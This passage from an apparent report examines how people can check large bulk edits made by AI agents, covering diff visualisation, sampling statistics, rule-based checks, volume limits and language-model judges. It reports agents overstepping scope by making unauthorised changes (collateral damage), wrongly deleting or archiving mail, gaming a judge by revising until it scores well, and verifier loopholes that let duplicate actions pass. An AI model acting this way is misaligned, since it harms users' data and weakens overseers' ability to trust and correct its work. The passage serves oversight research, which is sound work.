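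In one of the paper's scenarios, an analyst examines a table of measurements from several hundred cancer patients. Between May and September 2013, every value in the table changed slightly. The overview also has a single pink line, which marks a patient who was removed. The analyst learns from the project's records that the patient was removed because of a quality problem with the tissue sample, and finds that a script rescales the whole table whenever a patient is added or removed. The removal is visible among tens of thousands of changed cells because the overview shows removals in a different colour from changed values.

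A stray of the usual type is harder to see. TACO's overall measure is the number of changed cells divided by the total. In the fee example, that ratio is the same whether account 417 pays 1,050 or 1,500. The heat map does distinguish them, since the stray's increase of 500 is twice the largest correct one. But if the heat map is 600 pixels high, two accounts share each line of pixels. Niederer and colleagues warn that in large tables, different types of change may end up in a single pixel. Their prototype is also limited to tables in which every column contains the same kind of number.

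Rescaling can also make a table look completely changed. Niederer and colleagues suggest detecting such operations and displaying them differently. In *Revealing the Semantics of Data Wrangling Scripts With COMANTICS*, Xiong, Luo and colleagues (2022) developed software that infers the type of transformation from the differences between two tables, and used it to add information to TACO.

Niederer and colleagues chose not to formally compare TACO with other tools, arguing that this would only confirm the other tools' obvious limitations. Their evidence is two scenarios and feedback from a bioinformatician who worked with them and valued TACO for quality control. This doesn't establish that someone who hadn't been told about the missing patient would notice the pink line. They could have tested that without another tool by removing one row and asking people what had changed. The developers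 no longer maintain the software, according to *TACO*, Caleydo's GitHub page for the project.

### Do people notice what the charts show?

In a test with 16 professional data scientists, *Diff in the Loop* (Wang, Epperson and colleagues, 2022) found that visualizing differences between data sets helped them understand the implications of changes to their data. Understanding a change does not necessarily mean finding a mistake in it.

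In the AutoProfiler study, 16 experienced analysts had 30 minutes to examine 1,942 apartment listings with 13 columns, and the researchers told them that the data contained at least ten errors. Some participants used AutoProfiler, which updates its charts automatically, and others used a version with the same charts that they had to refresh themselves. Out of 16 errors and other findings, the two groups discovered an average of 7.4 and 6.9, which isn't a significant difference (p = 0.71).

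Nearly all 16 problems were visible in both versions, but the analysts missed more than half of them. Negative prices are impossible, yet 31% of the analysts didn't notice them. Only 44% found the unusually high or low prices, and only one person (6%) found the outliers in floor area. This is probably partly because participants had to open another panel to see the list of possible outliers.

The analysts' task was harder than checking a bulk edit because they didn't know the data and had no instruction to compare it with, but easier because they knew there were errors to find. The result is still a reason not to hide the smallest and largest changes behind a click. In the fee example, the software should print "largest increase: 50%, account 417" next to the average.

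## Sampling rows for inspection

Totals, groups and transition tables all count the lawyer's letter as one of 2,600 archived messages, so somebody has to read its row to notice that it was archived by mistake. An owner who won't read thousands of rows can read a sample. If a program picks the rows at random, a short formula gives the chance that the sample includes a mistake.

### The chance that a sample contains a stray

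Suppose a bulk edit consists of N edits, k of which are strays, and a program draws n of the edits without repeats. It could draw C(N, n) different samples, where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from N. Only C(N − k, n) of those samples contain no strays. So:

chance of at least one stray = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

Statisticians call this a hypergeometric probability. With a single stray, it reduces to n/N, which is the share of the list that the owner reads. A sample of 50 from 4,000 edits therefore contains the lawyer's letter 1.25% of the time, and a 95% chance requires 3,800 rows. The chances are much better when the agent has made more mistakes:

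| Rows read | Time at 5 seconds a row | 1 stray | 5 strays | 40 strays | 230 strays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 minutes | 1.25% | 6% | 40% | 95% |
| 300 | 25 minutes | 7.5% | 32% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 1 hour 23 minutes | 25% | 76% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3,800 | 5 hours 17 minutes | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If the agent has mistaken 230 supplier messages for newsletters, a sample that takes four minutes to read will almost certainly include at least one of them, but if it has misjudged only one message, the sample is very unlikely to include it. Even when the sample does include a misjudged message, the reader may not recognise the mistake.

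Sampling makes even less sense when a program can test every row, so it should be reserved for edits that somebody has to read and judge. In the fee example, a random sample of 50 of the 1,200 accounts would include account 417 about 4% of the time, while a list of the ratio of new to old fees for every account would always reveal it.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the owner reads 50 random edits and finds nothing wrong. The agent may have made no mistakes, or the sample may have missed them. To see how many mistakes could remain, the owner can ask how high the error rate would have to be before a clean sample became implausible. If a share p of all edits is wrong, the chance that n random edits are all correct is roughly (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper 95% bound on the error rate:

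(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For 50 rows, the shortcut gives 6%, or 240 edits. The exact calculation for 4,000 edits gives 5.8%, or about 230. With 230 strays in the list, one in twenty samples of 50 rows would still contain none of them.

This shortcut is the "rule of three", and doctors use it for complications they haven't yet seen. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. They credit it to Hanley, who wrote about it with Lippman-Hand in a 1983 medical article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" However, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, traces the rule's first discussion in medical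 journals to 1975 and describes its origin as unknown.

Auditors use tables that give the same results. McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* reproduces one from an American audit guide, with upper limits of 2.4% after 125 clean items, 1.5% after 200 and 1.0% after 300. One error in 300 items raises the limit from 1.0% to 1.6%, which in 4,000 edits means 64 possible strays instead of 40.

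A clean sample of 50 can't rule out that 230 edits are wrong, but it doesn't suggest that they are, though the bound is easy to misread as an estimate. What the owner should believe also depends on what they knew beforehand, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. The paper recommends including that knowledge in the calculation as a prior, a set of probabilities fixed before looking at the sample.

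For example, suppose the owner starts out thinking that the agent has either made no mistakes or made exactly one, with a 50% chance of each. After 50 clean rows, the chance of one mistake is:

(0.5 × 0.9875) / (0.5 × 0.9875 + 0.5) = 49.7%

The owner has learned almost nothing from the clean sample. If the two possibilities had instead been a perfect run and a run with 230 mistakes, the same sample would have cut the chance of the run with mistakes from 50% to about 5%.

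Adding upper bounds together can also overstate how many errors remain. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that the rule of three is deliberately pessimistic, and that combining several results compounds the pessimism. Suppose the owner divides the 4,000 edits into ten groups of 400 and reads 50 clean rows from each. The rule allows 6% in each group, or 24 strays, for a total of 240. But pooling the samples gives 500 clean rows from the whole list, and 3/500 allows only 24 strays in total. The owner needs one bound for the whole task, so a summary should give one, such as "50 random edits checked, none wrong; up to about 230 of the 4,000 could still be wrong", rather than only "spot check passed".

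### How auditors choose a sample size

Auditors looking for rare problems such as fraud first choose an error rate they couldn't tolerate, then calculate how many records they must read to probably find an error if the rate is that high. GAO's *Statistical Sampling*, a handbook from the audit office of the US Congress, calls this discovery sampling. In its example, auditors with 500 records must read 225 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error if 1% of the records, or five, are wrong. They stop at the first error and may then extend the review to every record.

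A single error in the sample is a good reason to read more records, but it doesn't show that the error rate is at least the intolerable one. The handbook says it does, yet according to its own table, a sample of 225 has a 45% chance of finding an error even when only one of the 500 records is wrong.

The required sample grows very differently depending on whether the auditors fix an error rate or a number of errors:

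| Records | Rows for a 95% chance if 1% are wrong | Rows for a 95% chance if 5 are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 225 | 225 |
| 4,000 | about 290 | about 1,800 |

The sample size needed to check for a given error rate barely depends on the number of records once that number is large. In an example from GAO, a sample that would need 100 items from a very large population needs 91 from a population of 1,000 and 98 from one of 4,000. This is why a survey of 1,000 people can describe a whole country. But if the number of errors stays fixed as the number of records grows, the sample has to grow in proportion to keep the same chance of catching one, so a single error is harder to find in a larger bulk edit.

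Random samples are good at measuring common problems. In another of GAO's examples, auditors check 100 of a supply depot's 12,000 requests and find that the depot couldn't fill 36 of them. They can estimate that it failed to fill 4,320 in all, give or take 1,204. Quadrupling the sample to 400 roughly halves the uncertainty, to 576. An estimate like this could help an owner decide whether to use the same agent again, but it wouldn't identify the individual mistakes outside the sample.

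Manufacturers use a related method, acceptance sampling, to decide whether to accept a whole batch. For batches of 3,001 to 4,000 items, one plan in GAO's handbook has the inspector check 210 and accept the batch if no more than seven are defective. Under this plan, a batch with 5.5% defects has at most a 10% chance of being accepted. In a task with 4,000 edits, that defect rate would mean 220 stray edits, and the owner would approve the task even after finding seven of them in the sample.

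GAO warns that these plans assume a continuous stream of similar items, such as ball bearings, and that their error rates hold over many batches. A single batch may come from several different processes. An agent's weekly sorting of the same mailbox is closer to such a stream than a one-off cleanup of 4,000 messages. A factory can also rework a bad batch, but if an agent wrongly archives a lawyer's letter, the user may miss a deadline.

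### Which rows to read

The first rows are the easiest to read, so many people will probably scroll through a screen or two and stop, without seeing any of the later edits. This is particularly risky with agents, whose behaviour can change during a long session, as when Yue's agent lost her instruction. Suppose an agent makes the first 3,000 edits correctly and gets 100 of the last 1,000 wrong. The first 50 rows contain none of these mistakes, but a random sample of 50 rows has a 72% chance of containing at least one.

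The agent shouldn't pick the rows either. If it selects "typical examples", it will tend to show newsletters that are obviously newsletters. Using a program to draw rows from the complete change list avoids this bias.

Random selection can still miss rare kinds of edit, so the program can instead divide the edits into groups, or strata, and take some rows from each. In the run with all four strays, the 4,001 edits form four groups by field, old value and new value. A sample with one row from each group takes 20 seconds to read and is certain to contain the deletion and the "Personal" label, because each is the only edit in its group. But the lawyer's letter has only a 1 in 2,600 chance of being the row drawn from the archived messages. Reading 50 rows from that group raises the chance to 1.9%.

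Common kinds of documents seem to turn up quickly even without grouping. Roitblat (2021), in *FOMO*, studied how many documents lawyers have to find before they have seen every topic in a collection. A fairly small number covered every topic, so further searching added no new ones. This is reassuring for topics with many documents, but less so for a single letter in a mailbox, which is more like one document than one topic. A lawyer may also need a particular document on a topic they have already seen.

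If rows are grouped by sender as well as by action, a sample of one row from each group is certain to include the lawyer's letter, because the agent archived nothing else from that sender. With the invented numbers used earlier for rarest-first lists, and with the deletion and the "Personal" label in groups of their own, there are 283 groups, so the sample takes about 24 minutes to read. A random sample of 283 rows would include the letter only 7% of the time. If the agent had archived 30 letters from the lawyer, one of them would still appear, which is an advantage over putting the rarest groups first. But if the agent had also archived 20 newsletters from the lawyer's address, the chance of drawing the letter would fall to 1 in 21.

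The program can also read more of the rows where a mistake is more likely or would do more harm. GAO advises auditors to group error-prone records separately and check a larger share of them. Suppose 100 of the archived messages, including the lawyer's letter, are from people the owner has written to. A sample of 50 could contain both singletons, 40 of these 100 messages and eight of the remaining 3,899 edits. The letter would then have a 40% chance of appearing, and the sample would take the same four minutes to read as a random one.

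Finally, the program can choose rows near the boundary of a change rule, where a small difference would have changed the outcome. If the agent archived messages more than 30 days old, the boundary rows are those from about day 29 to day 31. In the mail example, the inferred rule is that archived messages have an unsubscribe link, so the doubtful rows are the 53 archived messages without one. Reading 50 of them at random would include the lawyer's letter 94% of the time. It would miss a newsletter that the agent deleted, because nothing about that message was doubtful.

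| Rows chosen | Number of rows | Deletion | Lawyer's letter | "Personal" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 50 | 1.25% | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| One per field, old value and new value | 4 | certain | 0.04% | certain |
| One per sender as well | 283 | certain | certain | certain |
| More from risky edits | 50 | certain | 40% | certain |
| Near the rule's boundary | 50 | none | 94% | none |

The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, an American auditing standard, calls one sample more efficient than another if it achieves the same objective with fewer items. By that measure, nearly every method in the table is more efficient than random selection at finding the lawyer's letter. But each relies on a feature that separates the letter from the newsletters, such as its sender or its lack of an unsubscribe link. If the letter had come from a new address and contained such a link, the last two methods would probably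 have missed it too. Random selection doesn't require guessing what kind of mistake the agent made, so a few random rows are worth including in any sample.

Estimating the total number of strays from an uneven sample also requires a correction. Suppose the sample that favours risky edits includes all three strays. Three errors in 50 rows would suggest an error rate of 6%, or 240 strays in total. To correct this, the program counts each error as 1 divided by its row's chance of being sampled. The two singletons were certain to be included, so each counts as 1. The letter had a 40% chance, so it counts as 1/0.4, or 2.5. The corrected estimate is 4.5 strays, much closer to the true three. It can still be very rough, though. If one of the eight rows from the remaining edits had been wrong, it would have counted as 487 strays.

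### Sampling the items that the agent left alone

None of these samples can contain the overlooked supplier message, because it isn't in the change list. To catch it, the program has to draw a separate sample from the untouched messages. In the version of the mail example where the missed record is the only mistake, 1,000 messages are untouched, so a random sample of 50 has a 5% chance of including it.

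Lawyers call this kind of check an elusion test. In a lawsuit, each side may have to search its files and hand over the relevant ones, often using keywords or software that learns from lawyers' decisions. According to *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation (Part II)*, published by ACEDS, an association of legal discovery specialists, an elusion test uses a random sample of all the documents that nobody plans to hand over or read. The share of relevant documents in the sample, called the elusion rate, gives an estimate of how many the search missed.

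Courts have accepted the test and sometimes ordered it. *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown*, by the law firm Hunton, describes a case in which both sides had agreed on the keywords and the court found an elusion test reasonable and proportional. The other side would receive any relevant documents the test found and could use them to ask for further searches. In *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, a January 2023 order required Deal Genius to test the emails that its searches hadn't found or its reviewers had rejected. According to the ruling, reproduced on FindLaw, the company also had to disclose the sizes of this discard pile and the sample. A summary of a bulk edit should give both figures too, since "none missed in 50" means more for a pile of 60 messages than for one of 1,000.

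ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation (Part I)* criticises lawyers for usually choosing a sample size that gives 95% confidence and a margin of error between 2% and 5%, regardless of their data. By the standard formula, a 5% margin requires at most 385 documents from a very large set, and a 2% margin requires at most 2,401. For the 1,000 untouched messages, GAO's correction for small populations reduces these sample sizes to 278 and 706.

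A sample of 278 would take 23 minutes to read and have a 28% chance of including the overlooked supplier message. If none of the 278 were from a supplier, the owner could be 95% confident that the agent had missed no more than nine. That would help the owner judge whether the agent stopped early or misunderstood the instruction, but it wouldn't find the one message.

A search can also have a low elusion rate and still miss much of what it was meant to find. Suppose only 100 of the 5,000 messages are from suppliers, and the agent labels 50 of them and leaves the other 4,950 messages alone. The elusion rate is 50 out of 4,950, or about 1%, but the agent's recall, the share of supplier messages it found, is only 50%. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that testing the discard pile alone can make recall look better than it is. It recommends also sampling the documents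 that reviewers have already read, both those they marked as relevant and those they rejected. The owner of a mailbox should likewise sample the messages the agent acted on, because a supplier message that it mistook for a newsletter is in the archive, not among the untouched messages.

### Trial edits on Wikipedia

Reviewers can also inspect a sample before most of the edits are made. On the English-language Wikipedia, volunteers run programs called bots that may each edit tens of thousands of pages. Wikipedia's bot policy requires the operator to get approval for every new task. A group of experienced volunteers usually grants a short trial first, and the operator has to review the trial edits and repair any mistakes.

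Wikipedia's bot trials are small. In April 2024, *Bots/Requests for approval* listed a bot that would change "NFL Draft" to "NFL draft" in links on about 46,000 pages, with a trial of 50 edits. If 10% of the bot's edits were faulty, 50 random edits would include at least one faulty edit 99.5% of the time. If only one page were faulty, they would include it about 0.1% of the time. After a trial with no faults, the rule of three would still allow more than 2,700 faulty pages. These figures are generous because they assume a random sample, and a bot's trial edits may be the first pages on its list. The operator planned to edit 1,000 pages a day after the trial, so a fault noticed in the first few days would affect only part of the list.

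Other trials on the page differed in size and design. One bot, which would watch pages on other sites for changes and request matching edits on Wikipedia, was given a trial of five edits or 30 days, whichever came first. Another bot would add links to earlier discussions about the same template (a reusable piece of a page). The reviewer asked for up to 50 edits on new discussions and another 25 on old ones, in separate batches so that people could check each kind. This is a stratified sample, with a minimum number of rows from each group.

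Such trials exposed several faults in a bot that marked the week's 25 most popular articles. Its first run contained numerous errors, including a notice placed on the old address of a page that had moved and a new page whose title was a garbled piece of a headline. After repairs, the bot edited 21 of the next 25 pages correctly, skipped two because of a stray space in the source list, and created two pages by accident. The other two pages already had the notice. In a further trial, the operator thought all 25 edits were good, but a reviewer noticed an inconsistency in how the bot listed the rankings and asked for another 25 edits on a mix of pages that did and didn't show rankings. The trials worked because most of these faults were in the program and would have recurred.

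A trial of 50 messages would show a mailbox owner whether the agent deletes newsletters instead of archiving them or uses the wrong label for suppliers. The other messages would stay untouched until the owner had corrected the instruction. The trial wouldn't reveal an isolated mistake that the agent might later make on one of those messages.

Wikipedia's policy generally bars unsupervised bots from making edits that depend on context, such as spelling corrections, rather than relying on trials, because an operator can't foresee every case in which a correction would be wrong. It makes exceptions for operators who can demonstrate that no such mistakes will occur, for instance with a complete list of the changes, and for jobs such as undoing vandalism, if the community has agreed to accept a certain rate of mistakes. Before a bot adds sensitive categories to articles, a human should check the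 whole list of articles that it might affect.

Random sampling suits the vandalism bot because a sample can show whether its error rate is within the agreed limit. Deciding which messages are newsletters also depends on context, but the mailbox's owner hasn't agreed to lose one letter in 4,000. A random sample can estimate how often the agent mistakes a letter for a newsletter, but it will rarely include the misclassified letter.

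## Flagging edits that break a stated rule

A random sample will usually miss a lone mistake among 4,000 edits, but a program can check every edit against a rule in seconds. Rules inferred from the edits may already contain the agent's mistakes. A stated rule doesn't have this problem, because the user or an administrator sets it before the task, or at least without looking at the edits. The summary can then list every edit that breaks a rule, however rare, though it will miss mistakes that no rule forbids.

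### Turning an instruction into checks

An instruction to archive newsletters and label supplier mail doesn't mention deletions or letters from lawyers. Before software can test the edits, somebody has to spell out what the instruction leaves unsaid:

| Question | Mail example | Fee example |
|---|---|---|
| Which items may change? | inbox messages, except archiving mail from protected senders | the 1,200 accounts, except any with a fixed price |
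| Which actions and fields are allowed? | moving to the archive, adding a label | changing the fee |
| Which values are valid? | the only new label is "Suppliers" | old fee × 1.05, to within half a unit |
| What must stay the same? | the number of messages, their text, all other folders | the number of accounts, all other fields |
| How many changes are plausible? | no deletions, at most 3,500 archived | one per account |
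| What mustn't be left over? | an untouched message from a supplier's address | an account with its old fee |

The first five rows test the edits and their effects. The last row tests the items that the agent left alone.

The instruction to raise every fee by 5% determines nearly everything in the fee column. The mail column takes more thought, because a program can test the scope of a task only if some field records it. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave agents the task of raising order totals by 10% for Turkish customers only. That scope is easy to test if the database records each customer's country. But no field in a mailbox records whether a message is a newsletter, so the mail rule can use only the inbox and a list of protected senders. The list could contain a few people the owner names, or everyone the owner has ever written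 to.

People also disagree about what an instruction permits. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, has a written list of permitted changes for each task. Three people judged 106 possible changes without seeing these lists. They reached a clear majority on only 78, and agreed with the lists on 72 of those. In the other six cases, they would have allowed changes that the lists forbade, so the lists were slightly too strict.

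### Which strays the checks catch

| Stray | Check that catches it | When it gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted newsletter | actions | the rule allows deletions |
| "Personal" label | values | the rule allows any label |
| Lawyer's letter | scope | the lawyer isn't a protected sender |
| Overlooked supplier message | untouched items | the supplier's address isn't on the list |
| Fee of 1,500 | values | the rule allows any rise up to, say, 100% |

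The deletion and the 50% rise are easy to catch because the owner wants no deletions and the instruction gives the correct fee for every account. The "Personal" label goes unflagged if the rule only says that the agent may add labels.

The lawyer's letter passes every check except the one on protected senders, because the agent moved it between two allowed folders. An experiment on database repairs shows that the other checks do little to catch wrong targets. In *From Outcomes to Components* (2026), language models proposed 108 repairs, 33 of which selected the wrong rows. The researchers then replaced each proposed change with the correct one but kept the model's choice of rows. This made 17 repairs worse, because the correct change applied to rows that shouldn't have changed. All 17 edited the right field, so a check on fields would have passed them.

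An administrator can also enforce a rule about actions by setting permissions that block the forbidden ones. Kaya and colleagues tested this with small models on eight database systems, mostly using the restricted permissions that the vendors recommend. On most systems, these stopped agents from deleting whole tables but still let them delete individual rows. In an analysis added after the first results, the loss of original rows hardly changed on four of the systems, including PostgreSQL and MySQL. In the mail example, permission to archive but not delete would prevent the deletion but wouldn't protect the lawyer's letter.

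### Limits on the number of changes

Companies have long used volume limits in software that manages employees' accounts. Microsoft Entra Connect copies changes from a company's own user directory to Microsoft's cloud. A small mistake in the directory, such as renaming a department's folder, can make hundreds of people appear to have left. By default, an export with more than 500 deletions stops before deleting anything, and the administrator gets an email. The administrator can then list the pending deletions and either correct the directory or temporarily switch off the limit to allow them.

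Other limits use percentages. Okta, which manages employees' access to applications, stops an import that would remove too many of an application's users. The administrator can then cancel that import or let all imports continue (Okta's *Resolve import safeguard warnings on the Import Monitoring dashboard*). The default limit is 20% (Okta's *Enable or disable import safeguards*). The company-wide limit applies only if there are at least 100 application assignments (Okta's *Import safeguards*), presumably because a few departures from a small team could exceed 20%. Omada, another company in this field, has separate percentages for new, modified and deleted objects, but they're all zero by default, which switches the limits off.

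These limits can't detect a single stray deletion. One deletion is well under 500, and one message in 5,000 is only 0.02%. Omada's percentages are whole numbers, so even its strictest setting of 1% would allow 49 deletions in a mailbox of that size. A limit of 500 might not have stopped the agent in the OpenClaw case either, if it deleted just over 200 messages. Deletions can also get past a limit if they are spread over time. Entra Connect runs every 30 minutes, and Microsoft says the limit counts only the deletions in that period, so at 500 per run, 24,000 deletions could go through in a day.

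A volume limit catches a single stray edit only when the correct number of edits is known exactly. The mailbox owner expects no deletions, so the deletion limit can be zero, which forbids them. But nobody knows in advance that the mailbox contains 2,599 newsletters and not 2,600. A limit of 3,500 archived messages is still useful because it would catch an agent that archived the whole inbox.

Entra Connect can stop before deleting anything because it prepares the whole list of changes first. An agent that acts on one message at a time would already have deleted 500 messages when it reached the limit. A volume limit can prevent damage only if the software collects and counts the agent's edits before making any of them.

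### Tests that forbid every unexpected change

Listing every possible mistake in advance is impractical. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that scoring guides for agents often can't cover side effects in advance, such as an unrequested item in a shopping cart. The alternative is to list the allowed changes and flag everything else.

Several benchmarks for agents work this way. AppWorld, which Trivedi and colleagues released in 2024, simulates nine apps, including Gmail, Spotify and the payment service Venmo. *ProST* (2025) gives AppWorld's size as 101 database tables with 370,000 rows. After each task, a program checks the database for the requested changes and for changes to other data, which AI researchers call collateral damage.

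These checks catch only errors in the things they compare. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) repeated the last action in correct solutions to 48 AppWorld tasks. In one task, the correct solution sent three payment requests to colleagues who owed money for a dinner. Abrich's version sent one of them twice, and AppWorld's tests passed it because they matched requests to people without counting them. Duplicates passed the tests in six tasks, all built from two templates. After Abrich added a check on the number of new records, the tests rejected all six and still passed the correct runs.

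Abrich found a similar gap in WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks in a web browser. When its program checked a form only after submission, it passed all 36 valid runs with an extra field filled in. But neither benchmark passed a run in which Abrich had left out requested work or entered a wrong value that changed the result. He designed these tests after reading the benchmarks' code, so the results don't show how common such gaps are. They do suggest that people who write checks focus on whether the requested change happened.

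Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, describe a stricter method. Their benchmark has 224 tasks in copies of four office services, including Slack and Google Calendar. It compares snapshots of all the tables from before and after each task. Every expected change has an entry that gives:

- whether the agent should add, delete or update something
- which table it belongs to
- what its fields must contain
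- how many such changes there should be

Any other change reduces the score to zero, however much of the task the agent completed. The only exceptions are changes to fields on an ignore list, such as the time of the last update. Without documentation for the services, the nine models passed between 29% and 76% of the tasks. Unfinished tasks also count as failures, so these figures don't show how often the models made unexpected changes.

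*Task Success Is Not Enough* measures them more directly. It records each successful change as a combination of tool, action, item, fields and whether anyone outside the organisation can see it. Then:

collateral damage = changes made − (changes the user authorised + routine side effects)

The only routine side effect it allows is marking a message as read while acting on it. In one task, the user asks the agent to answer a client's complaint about a slow service, and the agent is allowed only to reply to that email. Four of the 11 models also added a comment to a related support ticket, which counts as collateral damage even though the reply was correct.

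Across all the tasks, *Task Success Is Not Enough* found collateral damage in 15.2% of runs, ranging from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous and the agent should have asked a question first, and 8.4% otherwise. In the unambiguous tasks that authorised some change, 70% of the forbidden changes were to items the agent wasn't allowed to change at all. A scope check is therefore more useful than its small contribution to the mail example might suggest. As in the earlier benchmarks, the collateral damage rates are per run, not per edit.

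The person who writes a benchmark task can name the exact messages that should change, but the owner of a mailbox uses an agent to avoid having to find them. An entry such as "inbox messages may move to the archive" would also allow the agent to archive the lawyer's letter. In the mail example, Agent-Diff's method would therefore catch the deletion and the "Personal" label but not the letter. It would catch a wrong fee because the company can calculate the correct fee for each account.

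### Letting a language model check the edits

A language model can check conditions that aren't recorded in any field. The software gives it the instruction, an edit and the message, and prompts it to check whether the instruction allows the edit. The model might distinguish a letter about a court date from a newsletter, even if the owner never listed the lawyer as a protected sender.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured how well this works in a simulated customer-support desk. A script handled 100 cases correctly, and a program then made 300 faulty runs by changing one thing in each, such as skipping the check that a customer was entitled to a refund.

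| Checker | Faulty runs flagged | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Eight fixed rules | 67% | 0% |
| Medium model, reading only the request and final reply | 61% | 33% |
| Same model, told to check every step | 86% | 0% |
| Smaller model, told to check every step | 99% | 100% |

The smaller model's 99% is uninformative because it also flagged every correct run. The medium model's 61% is also misleading, because when a fault left the final reply unchanged, that model flagged faulty runs exactly as often as correct ones. When told to check every step, it flagged all of these faults. A checking model therefore needs the change list, not just the agent's account of its work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that models treat an agent's confident language as evidence that it finished, so the software should probably leave the agent's closing message out of the checking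 model's input.

There were no false alarms in 100 correct runs, but the true rate could be as high as 3.6%. If a model flagged 3.6% of correct edits, 4,000 edits would produce about 144 false alarms. Reading them would take 12 minutes, which is acceptable if the list also includes the lawyer's letter. The models in this test were small, and a larger one might do better. But the letter may be harder to catch than Mohammadi's faults, because each of those broke a written procedure, while flagging the letter requires a judgement about what counts as a newsletter.

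Results from other settings are roughly in line with this. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) hand-checked 150 of a model's verdicts on agents' errors and found 89.3% correct. In *ACE* (2026), Jang, Lee and colleagues had a model score an agent's edits to slide presentations from the instruction and a list of the elements added, removed or modified. When people compared two versions and had a clear preference, the model agreed with them 80% of the time on which one followed the instruction better. Choosing the better of two presentations is easier than finding one wrong edit among thousands.

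A program is still the better choice when it can check the rule by reading a field. *OpenComputer* (2026) describes an agent that typed a long entry into one spreadsheet cell instead of splitting it between two. The sheet looked almost right, so a model judging the image could easily miss the mistake, but a program reading the cells detects it at once.

### When the agent writes its own rule

Few people will fill in a table of permitted actions and values before tidying their inbox. If the agent fills it in for them, any misunderstanding it has may end up in the rule as well as in the edits, as with inferred rules.

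*EPISTEME* (2026) describes a partial safeguard for coding agents. The agent declares what type of action it's about to take, and a separate program compares this with the files that actually changed. The program can detect, for example, that an action declared as read-only changed a file. It can't detect an unwanted edit that the agent declared correctly.

Asking the agent to list its intended changes first also has a limited effect. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tested this with three models, and collateral damage fell significantly in only one. Telling the agents to stop and ask the user before making external changes, or changing items the user hadn't named, reduced collateral damage by 52% to 71%. But the agents' task completion rate fell by 13 to 17 percentage points, and 5% to 12% of runs still had collateral damage.

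Using a second model as the judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) found that models overestimate how many criteria a program can check, and tend to be wrong about the same ones. This evidence is narrow because it covers only 24 criteria from one company's credit agent. An agent can also learn to satisfy a particular judge. Jang and colleagues had their agent revise its slides until they met the judge's standard, which raised that judge's scores for the revised slides by an average of 0.94 points out of 5. Scores from two other models that played no part in the revisions rose by only 0.61 and 0.56.

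A sensible compromise is to have a model draft the rules from the instruction before it reads any mail, the owner confirm them, and an ordinary program run them. Six lines are short enough for the owner to read properly, and an owner who sees "may add any label" can correct it. The owner could still forget to protect the lawyer's mail, but the agent's opinion of the letter wouldn't affect the rule.

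### False alarms and gaps

A tighter rule catches more strays and usually flags more correct edits. Suppose all four mail strays happen in one run, and 100 of the archived messages, including the lawyer's letter, are from people the owner has written to. Suppose also that 30 untouched messages are from suppliers' addresses, but that 29 of them are greetings and invitations that don't need a label. Adding one rule at a time gives:

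| Rule added | Total flags | Strays caught so far |
|---|---|---|
| No deletions | 1 | 1 |
| No new label except "Suppliers" | 2 | 2 |
| Nothing archived from people the owner has written to | 102 | 3 |
| No untouched messages from suppliers' addresses | 132 | 4 |

The first two rules raise no false alarms. The other two raise 128, but the whole list of flags takes 11 minutes to read, compared with five and a half hours for the change list. If the owner instead protects three or four named people, the third rule might flag only a few messages, but the owner has to remember to include the lawyer.

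In the fee example, the tolerance makes all the difference:

| Allowed new fee | Flags | Is the 1,500 fee flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| Any rise up to 100% | 0 | no |
| A rise of 4.5% to 5.5% | 1 | yes |
| Exactly 5%, although the company rounds to whole units | about 1,140 | yes |

The last figure assumes that the old fees are whole numbers with evenly spread endings, so only one in 20 would rise by exactly 5% without rounding. The rule technically flags the stray fee, but the owner would have to find it among more than a thousand correct ones.

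False alarms are hard to predict from tidy test data. Mohammadi added a rule requiring the support desk's steps to follow a fixed order. It caught all 50 faults of the type it was meant to catch and flagged none of the script's correct runs. But when a real agent did the work, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that had passed the original eight rules, since an agent can do the job properly in a different order. Trying a new rule on an earlier task that the owner has already checked would reveal such false alarms.

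False alarms often come from one or two rules. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested three checks on computer commands before they ran. Together, they caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10% of valid ones. The two exact checks, on whether the command was correctly written and whether the program existed, caught half of the errors with no false alarms. All the false alarms came from the third, which relied on incomplete help pages to decide whether a command's options were valid.

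The software can enforce some rules more strictly than others. It can block any deletion, because the owner never wants one in this task. But refusing to archive any message from a known sender would leave 99 newsletters in the inbox, so it's better to allow those edits and list them for review. The software should group the list by rule, with the smallest group first. Otherwise the deletion could end up among 131 other flags, most of them harmless.

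## Ranking unusual edits for review

Stated rules catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to forbid, so an owner who forgets to protect the lawyer's mail gets no warning about the letter. A ranking doesn't require anyone to predict the mistake. A program compares each edit with the typical edit in the same task and puts the outliers, those far from typical, at the top of a list. The owner reads down the list for as long as they have time. The lawyer's letter may come in the first 20 lines or after several hundred, depending mostly on which features the program compares.

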